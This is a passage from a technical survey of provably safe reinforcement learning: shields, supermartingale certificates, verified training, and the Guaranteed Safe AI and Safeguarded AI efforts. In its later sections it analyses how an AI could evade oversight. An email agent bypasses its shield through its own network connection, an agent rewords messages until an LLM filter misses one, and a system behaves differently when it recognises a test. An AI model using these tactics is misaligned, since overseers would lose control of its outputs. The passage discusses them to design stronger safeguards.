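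Their worked example has two states, which could be left and right of the centreline. Suppose the aircraft is on the left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now outputs "left", as it does for 70–90% of images from the left and 20–40% of those from the right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being on the left is now at least

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.54,$$

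and at most 0.87. If steering right is safe only on the left, the shield allows it with $\beta=0.5$ and blocks it with $\beta=0.6$.

The resulting guarantee weakens quickly over time. With high confidence in the intervals, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action which is safe in the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. Even with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.95$, this bound is only 36% after 20 steps. The intervals also apply only to conditions like those in the labelled images. Fog, for example, changes the error rates by an amount that can't be estimated from images of clear days.

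Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields, each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The table shows the results of 200 simulated runs, with 20 steps per run for taxiing and 25 for a grid with obstacles.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Full history, point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
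| Full history, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues found no safe set in the taxiing task, so it blocked almost every run from the start. With obstacles, it got stuck in nearly every run. In a separate taxiing test with different perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Computing the intervals' full consequences was practical only for the two tasks in the table. For larger tasks, Scarbro and Mangal used a sampling method that needs less computation but has no safety proof. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) also combines an image classifier with a history of observations, and discounts the classifier's output when it is uncertain, but its method plans for reward and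 has no shield.

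## Trained controllers proved safe after learning

A shield has to read the state and check every action for as long as the agent runs. The alternative is to train a controller first and then prove that it is safe, after which it can run without a shield. Training itself has no safety guarantee, so Krasowski and colleagues leave such methods out of their survey of provably safe reinforcement learning. The missing guarantee matters less if the agent trains in a simulator, and the proof needs a model of the environment anyway.

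The proof is often a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. A program checks that the function has a few properties that together imply the policy is safe. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use certificates for an agent that must cross a set of rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbs its movements. Their certificates are supermartingales, quantities that never rise on average from one step to the next.

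### A number that falls on average

Suppose a robot walks along a row of cells numbered 0 to 4. The goal is cell 0, a pit is cell 4, and the robot starts in cell 1. Its policy is to walk towards the goal, but the floor is slippery. Each step takes it one cell towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one cell towards the pit with probability 0.2. Now assign a number $V$ to each cell:

| Cell | 0 (goal) | 1 (start) | 2 | 3 | 4 (pit) |
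|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Average of $V$ one step later | – | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | – |

From every cell between the goal and the pit, $V$ falls on average. It starts at 1 and has to reach 27 for the robot to fall in. By the same argument as for the violation budget in the media streaming section, the robot therefore falls into the pit with probability at most 1/27, or 3.7%. (The exact figure is 1.2%.)

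Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this idea into a certificate for continuous systems. It is a continuous function $V$ with four properties:

1. $V$ is never negative.
2. $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, for some $\lambda>1$.
4. In every state $x$ outside the goal with $V(x)\le\lambda$, the next step lowers $V$ on average by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon>0$:

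$$\mathbb E_\omega\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big]\le V(x)-\epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\omega$ the random disturbance and $f$ the function that gives the next state. If such a $V$ exists, the probability that the system reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state is at least $1-1/\lambda$. A guarantee of 99% requires $\lambda=100$.

The fourth property also ensures progress. $V$ can't fall by $\epsilon$ on average forever without becoming negative, so with probability 1 every run ends either at the goal or in a state where $V$ is at least $\lambda$. The guarantee has no time limit, and it covers "the robot eventually reaches the goal", which is not a safety specification.

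The certificate is valid only for the assumed disturbances. If the robot actually slips towards the pit with probability 0.3, the average of $V$ one step after cell 2 is 3.4 instead of 2.6, so $V$ rises on average. The robot then falls in with probability 4.7%, above the proven limit of 3.7%. A controller that runs alone has no monitor to detect the difference.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

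For most control tasks, nobody can write down $V$ by hand. Žikelić and colleagues use a loop with two programs, a learner and a verifier:

1. PPO trains a policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
2. A second neural network learns $V$. Its training loss is positive whenever one of the properties fails at a sampled state.
3. The verifier checks the properties over the whole state space.
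4. If the check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, called counterexamples. The learner adds them to its training data and retrains both networks, and the verifier repeats the check on a finer grid.

The loop ends when the check succeeds or the time runs out.

The verifier can't test infinitely many states one by one. It lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point, and it fills the gaps using Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. With constants $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, the fourth property holds everywhere if every relevant grid point $\tilde x$ satisfies

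$$\mathbb E_\omega\big[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),\omega))\big]<V(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

If a state is within $\tau$ of the grid point, its value differs from the grid point's by at most $\tau L_V$, and its average value one step later differs by at most $\tau L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)$. The margin $\tau K$ covers both differences.

With $L_V=5$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=2$, $K$ is 20. On a grid with $\tau=0.01$, $V$ must fall by more than 0.2 at every point. With $\tau=0.001$ it only has to fall by more than 0.02, but a three-by-three square then needs about 9 million grid points instead of 90,000. The training loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, since smaller ones allow a coarser grid.

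The verifier can't calculate the average exactly either, because $V$ is a neural network. It divides the possible disturbances into small ranges, computes an upper limit for $V$ on each, and averages these limits, weighted by probability. It finds each limit by passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and tracking the range of possible outputs. All these approximations are conservative, so a successful check is a proof, but a failed one doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

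In the 2022 experiments, with up to three hours per run, the loop proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task. Žikelić and colleagues also tested the loop on policies that had received only a fifth of the usual PPO training. When it could change only the certificate, it failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the simple system and 80.9% for collision avoidance but still failed on the pendulum. In practice, proving a controller safe after learning often means retraining it until a proof exists, which works only if the controller is already reasonably good.

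### Nine rooms

The 2023 test environment is a three-by-three grid of rooms, each one unit wide. The agent moves up to 0.1 units per step in each direction, plus noise, and must get from one corner room to the opposite one. The loop found no certificate for the whole task, and the policy trained for it with PPO sometimes hit a wall.

Žikelić and colleagues therefore split the task into shorter trips between room centres. Each trip gets its own policy and certificate, and the program searches for the highest probability it can prove. Every guarantee holds from anywhere in the trip's starting region, so the probabilities multiply along a route. With rooms numbered by column and row, the verified route was:

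| Trip | Proven probability of success |
|---|---|
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 72.3% |
| (0,1) to (2,1) | 61.5% |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

The program verified nine trips, with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. It failed on others, including one on the simplest route. Each trip had a four-hour time limit, but the paper doesn't report the running times.

A guarantee of 33% allows the agent to fail in two runs out of three. The controller probably does much better, since none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted touched a wall. To prove 99% for the whole route, each trip would need a guarantee of about 99.7%, which requires a $\lambda$ of about 300.

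Žikelić and colleagues also proved a better bound, $1-\gamma^N/\lambda$, for the same certificate. Here $\gamma<1$ is the factor by which $V$ falls on average in each step, and $N$ is the smallest number of steps in which $V$ could climb from 1 to $\lambda$. In their example, with $\gamma=0.99$, $L_V=5$, steps of 0.1 and $\lambda=100$, the bound is almost 99.9% instead of 99%.

However, those numbers can't occur together in the nine rooms. With $L_V=5$, $V$ can differ by at most 30 between opposite corners of the square, so it can't rise from 1 to 100. If a wall is 0.4 units from the start, $L_V$ must be at least $99/0.4\approx250$. The agent could reach that wall in four steps, so $N$ is at most 4 and the new bound is 99.04%.

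The steepness of $V$ is the main obstacle to high guarantees, as Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, explain. To prove 99.9999%, $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Over 0.4 units, that requires a Lipschitz constant of 2.5 million and an impossibly fine grid. Their network learns the logarithm of $V$ instead, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8, so a constant of 35 may be enough. The fourth property becomes

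$$\log\mathbb E_\omega\big[e^{V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))}\big]\le V(x)-\epsilon,$$

where $V$ now stands for the logarithm. This condition gives more weight to unlucky outcomes and is harder to satisfy, but the lower threshold more than makes up for it in practice. Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for neural networks and refine the grid only where a finer one could help. With these changes they verified policies at probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

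### A verified shield that improves during training

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, bring the verifier into the training process, so that exploration is safe as well. Verifying the neural network after every update was not feasible, since the best tools of the time failed to verify a single network from their tasks within half an hour. Their method, REVEL, verifies only a simpler policy $g$. For this policy it finds an invariant $\phi$, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that $g$ never leaves. The agent combines $g$ with a neural network $f$:

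$$
h(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\phi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

where $P^{\#}(s,a)$ contains every state that might follow action $a$ under a worst-case model. This is a shield with a backup policy, and its safety depends on $g$ and $\phi$ but not on the network. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** The neural network learns to imitate $g$.
2. **Update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. Since $g$ and $\phi$ don't change, every intermediate version of the agent is safe.
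3. **Project.** The program looks for a new simple policy that imitates the improved agent as closely as possible and that the verifier can prove safe. This becomes the new $g$, with a new $\phi$.

The simple policies divide the state space into regions and use a linear controller in each. Before adjusting a controller, the program proves that all parameter values in a box around the current ones are safe. If the adjustment would take the parameters outside the box, the program moves them back to its edge. Each proof covers only a small neighbourhood, but over many adjustments the controller can move far from where it started.

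Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with constrained policy optimisation and with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, which they trained with a penalty for violations. Both methods broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks, in one case more than 9,900 times per run. REVEL also outperformed a version of itself with a fixed shield in four tasks, in two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise control task, REVEL's agent closed the gap sooner and braked later than the agent with the fixed shield, without crashing.

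The shield updates took one or two minutes in the two simplest tasks and between 1.5 and 7.7 hours in the others, where they accounted for most of the training time. The final policy still includes the monitor and $g$, so REVEL still needs a shield when deployed. Its worst-case model stays fixed throughout training. Anderson and colleagues built the models by hand from the physics of each task, using straight lines as upper and lower limits for curved functions. If the real system exceeds those limits, updating the shield won't correct the error.

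### Proofs over a limited number of steps

Verifiers for neural networks have since become fast enough to check the network itself during training. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses such a verifier to prove that a controller is safe from every state in a given starting region, but only for the first $K$ steps rather than for unlimited time. The verifier computes a box that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that no box overlaps an unsafe region.

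Each box is larger than necessary, and the excess compounds. If every step made the box 5% too wide, it would be twice as wide as necessary after 15 steps and 11 times as wide after 50. The training therefore starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually, favouring controllers that keep the boxes small. The program also records regions that came close to a violation at shorter horizons, so that later training doesn't make them unsafe again. If some starting states remain unproven, it trains additional controllers for them and chooses among the controllers at the start of each run.

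| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The other five methods use soft constraints and don't train controllers to be easy to verify, which explains part of the gap. The verified controllers earned similar rewards except in lane keeping, where they scored 214 and the best alternative scored 383.

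An episode lasts 500 steps, so the proof covers at most the first sixth of it. Wu and colleagues also simulated full episodes from 10 million sampled starting states per task and found no violation, which is strong evidence about the simulated system but not a proof. They acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than one based on an invariant set. The proof also doesn't cover differences between a real vehicle and their model of the car or drone, which is itself a neural network without random disturbances.

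More recent work also lengthens the verified horizon step by step. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) does this for controllers that work from images. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) uses a similar schedule to train the network that models the system, with a loss that includes the computed reachable sets. The same procedure can train controllers.

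### What learning alone can promise

All of these proofs start from a model of the environment. Without one, an agent can't guarantee safety on its first step, but it might still learn a good policy from enough experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that for most rules in linear temporal logic, no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees a good policy.

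They use a standard definition of successful learning, "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy must satisfy the rule with a probability within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

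Suppose an agent is in a room with two buttons. One opens the exit with probability $p$ each time the agent presses it, and the other opens a trapdoor with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and its goal is to eventually reach the exit. If it keeps pressing the same button, it succeeds with probability 1 if that button opens the exit and fails with probability 1 otherwise.

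Until something opens, the agent can only guess. After $N$ presses, it has still seen nothing with probability $(1-p)^N$, and half of its guesses are then wrong. To keep the error probability at or below $\delta$, it needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

For $\delta=0.1$, this is 16 presses if $p=0.1$, about 1,600 if $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of presses is enough. The same problem arises for the safety rule "never fall through the trapdoor", even with a simulator that can start from any state.

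This changes if the rule has a time limit, such as "don't fall through the trapdoor during the first 100 presses". If $p$ is one in a million, pressing the wrong button breaks the rule in only one run in 10,000, so a wrong guess hardly matters. With a tolerance of 1%, the choice of button matters only if $p$ is above about 0.0001, and then 16,000 presses are enough to find the right one with 90% confidence. The designer can therefore fix the number of samples without knowing $p$.

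Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a temporal-logic rule is learnable in this sense if and only if whether a run satisfies it can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. The rule that a tank doesn't overflow in the next hour is therefore learnable, unlike the rule that it never overflows. Ordinary reinforcement learning has such guarantees for discounted rewards because discounting makes distant rewards negligible, which works much like a time limit.

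They also tested existing algorithms for temporal-logic objectives on an environment like the one with two buttons. As they lowered $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more samples to find a near-optimal policy with 90% probability. The theorem covers the worst case over all environments, so an algorithm may still learn well in a particular one or converge eventually, but the designer can't tell in advance how long that will take.

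Yang and colleagues describe several ways around the limit. The designer can use a rule with a time limit, or a relaxed version of the logic that works similarly to discounting. An algorithm can also report the best guarantee it has found when time runs out, although that guarantee may be useless. Or the designer can supply knowledge about the environment, such as a minimum probability for every possible transition, which the shields in the media streaming section also use. If $p$ is at least 0.001, about 1,600 presses are enough in the example. The guarantee for the nine rooms has no time limit either, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the verifier of Žikelić and colleagues is given the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise.

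## Guaranteed safe AI: extending the approach to general AI systems

The shields and certificates described so far protect drones, trains and game characters, where someone could write down the physics or rules that matter for safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* the same kind of guarantee for AI systems in general, including systems that give medical advice, design molecules or manage data centres. They argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

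Under the proposal, an AI's output takes effect only after a verifier has approved it, or has approved the AI as a whole in advance. Each component has a counterpart in the water tank's shield:

| Component | In the water tank | In the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| World model | level bands and ranges for the flow rates | how the AI's outputs affect the world, including people, networks and biology where they matter |
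| Safety specification | level limits and the three-second rule | limits on harm, at a level of risk that the public has ideally helped to set |
| Verifier | the algorithm that finds the winning region | a program that proves the rule, or proves an upper limit on the probability of breaking it |
| Monitor and backup | an optional alarm | a check on the model during use, and a trusted system that can take over |

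The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include more outcomes than can actually occur. This is the same conformance requirement, applied to a much larger environment.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models range from level 0, which has no model, to level 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the rule has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Even at the lowest of these three, the verifier must quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unchecked.

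People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing the ways a person might behave, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all. A person then has the same role as the opponent in the tank's safety game, and the designer faces the same trade-off. For an AI that answers questions about medicines, if the model of the patient allows them to respond to any sentence by swallowing the whole packet, no answer can be proved safe, but if the model leaves this out, the proof doesn't cover a patient who does it.

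### Objections to modelling an open world

The most basic objection is that nobody can build a conforming model of an open world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such models in its research agenda but calls them challenging to construct. Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the real environment with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. But $\epsilon$ is hard to know. Dalrymple and colleagues say that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and past data are of little use for estimating how often a model fails in those.

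They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That conclusion does not seem to follow. An AI planning a break-in has to predict only what happens along its own route and can correct the plan on the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

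Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can dispute them. This is an advantage over testing, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

The most practical reply is to start with narrow domains. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make the pathogens on a fixed list takes little more than a reliable comparison of sequences, while proving that it can't make anything harmful to humans takes a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues count the fixed-list guarantee among the "low-hanging fruit", along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. The broader guarantee is one of their more ambitious examples, and there they ask only for a conservative limit on the risk.

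Even a perfect model of the dynamics needs a starting state, which for the train was a position and a speed. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. They propose inferring the missing facts from data and staying cautious about the rest. A worst-case model would have to include patients with every possible allergy, and would probably rule out every drug. A probabilistic limit is more realistic. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the reaction's true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, at least for patients like those in the trial.

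A strong optimiser makes rare errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose a verifier with a slightly wrong model approves one harmful plan for every 100,000 it checks. That might be tolerable if plans were proposed at random. But an AI that compares a million plans has about ten of these among its options, and it will pick one of them if the harmful shortcut is also what makes a plan score well. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications as Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. The argument applies equally to world models.

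Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to be something the AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This helps less if the AI is also maximising performance on a task. In the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, the shielded agents' best actions were at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model matters most. A model that covers everything has no errors to exploit, so the objection again depends on whether the model conforms to reality, with less tolerance for gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues also add a runtime monitor and suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. As with the cars, the monitor detects a violation of the model only after it has happened, and some harms are irreversible by then.

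### Two rules for an assistant that sends email

Harm is also hard to define, and how hard depends heavily on the rule. Two rules illustrate this for a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as sending an email or running code.

The first rule is "contact only listed addresses". If $L$ is the list, the rule in temporal logic is

$$G\big(\text{send}(m,r)\to r\in L\big),$$

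which means that whenever the agent sends a message $m$ to a recipient $r$, the recipient is on the list. A small program between the agent and the mail server can enforce this as a shield. To turn the filter into a guarantee, someone has to prove three things:

1. The program lets a message through only if every recipient is on the list, including those who get a copy.
2. Everything the agent sends goes through the program. An agent that can run code might otherwise open its own network connection or put its message into a calendar invitation.
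3. The agent can't change the list or the program.

The rule then holds whatever the language model writes, even if it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The proof needs no model of people because, like the proof for the traffic-light shield of 2015, it concerns only outputs that the shield controls. The "world" it has to model is the computer and its software. Without the second and third proofs, the designer has a precise rule and a sensible check, but no guarantee that the agent can't get around the check. Even the full proof doesn't cover what happens if a listed colleague forwards the message.

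The second rule is "do not mislead anyone". Suppose the agent writes that a bridge passed its inspection, but the inspection was in 2009. The sentence is true, but it may mislead someone who is deciding whether to drive a truck across it today. Whether it does depends on what the reader already knows and will infer, so a verifier would need a model of the reader as well as the facts about the bridge.

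One could instead forbid the agent to write anything it "believes" to be misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same approach for harmful advice and note that it requires a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. They add that people disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and that rules against lying have similar problems.

A designer can have a second language model read every message and block the misleading ones. This filter relies on a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, which is level 2 of 7 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications. It proves nothing about the messages it lets through. Suppose it catches 99% of misleading messages, and the agent rewords each blocked message and tries again. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63%.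 With the address rule, 100 attempts give the agent no better chance than one. Tests can put a statistical limit on the filter's error rate, but only for messages like those in the tests, and an agent that learns what the filter misses will write different ones.

Some systems may combine a formal proof with a neural network's judgment. For example, a designer could prove that every message a neural network classifies as medical advice goes to a doctor first. The proof would cover the routing but not the accuracy of the classification. A designer could instead use a narrower rule that a program can check, such as "every figure in the message matches the company's accounts". That would prevent some false statements, though the agent could still mislead by choosing which figures to mention.

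Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by proposing rules and finding cases where two candidate rules disagree. They also recommend stating the rule for the whole system when rules for its parts are hard to define. For example, nobody can say formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to define. This works for collisions because they are physical events, but a false impression in someone's mind has no comparable physical definition.

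### Cheaper proofs, and whether models get cheaper too

Even the address rule requires proofs about a mail program and the operating system it runs on. Until recently, such proofs could take years of expert work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for the compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20.

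In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed them many random inputs and check for crashes. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The small core of the proof checker Rocq verifies every step, so nobody has to read them.

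The comparison with seL4 isn't exact, since that proof showed that the kernel meets its specification, which is more than not crashing. But AI has also sped up proofs in pure mathematics. Mathematicians had expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but an Anthropic model finished it in 11 days, SiliconANGLE reports. The first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which theorems depend on which, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

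A theorem about numbers doesn't depend on a model matching the real world, and the libraries needed little new specification, because "doesn't crash" is an easy rule to specify and the tests already existed. The proofs about the libraries do need a model of the computer, and Anthropic's covers a RISC-V processor running one self-contained program. It leaves out multithreading, code loaded while a program runs, and hardware faults. Most people run these libraries on other processors and load them while a program is running, which the model doesn't cover.

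There is some evidence that AI also reduces the work of building this kind of model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a model of the much more complicated x86 processors, which human experts and AI built in about six weeks, along with proof tools and the first results. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version. The main proof covers a complete run of a program, but it assumes one specific processor, an operating system that always grants requests for memory, and no outside interference. The last assumption would need particular care if the program were guarding an AI agent.

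Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof does not show that the description matches how Python actually behaves, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

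Models of software are unusually easy to check against the real system, because processors come with manuals and a researcher can run a million experiments overnight without hurting anyone. AI can write a model of an epidemic or a patient just as quickly, but checking it requires data from real outbreaks or patients. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as readable programs, and they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. Easier proofs would help with shields like those of Feng and colleagues, where an expert has to find an invariant for the train, but the limits on the train's brakes would still have to come from measurements.

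Models can fail even in software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a memory error in the runtime system of Lean, the language the program was written in. The proof covered only the program, not the runtime beneath it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company and so have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the examples support it.

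### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest effort described here to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple started the £59 million programme in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

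ARIA has since changed the plan. Part of the money was meant for a team that would train AI to write models and proofs. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial models were likely to gain many of these abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this training went to tools for modelling and verification instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

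Ammann justifies that starting point by citing the urgent need and the potential for progress. Conforming models are also easiest to get for software, so the choice is consistent with the objections above. The longer-term plans still include power grids, medical devices and climate models. The specifications might, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for every misfortune, but it requires modeling what would happen both with and without the AI's actions.

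So far, the programme's results are mainly theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on mathematical languages for world models, on certifying AI agents, and on extending supermartingale certificates, like those for the nine rooms, to rules in temporal logic. Several theory projects have closed. In April 2026, two funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. The thesis still describes the common toolkit and the demonstrations on important real systems as goals.

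ARIA has also put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The open questions Ammann lists for it include how quickly the methods can move beyond cybersecurity and how reliable the AI that writes the models and proofs will remain.
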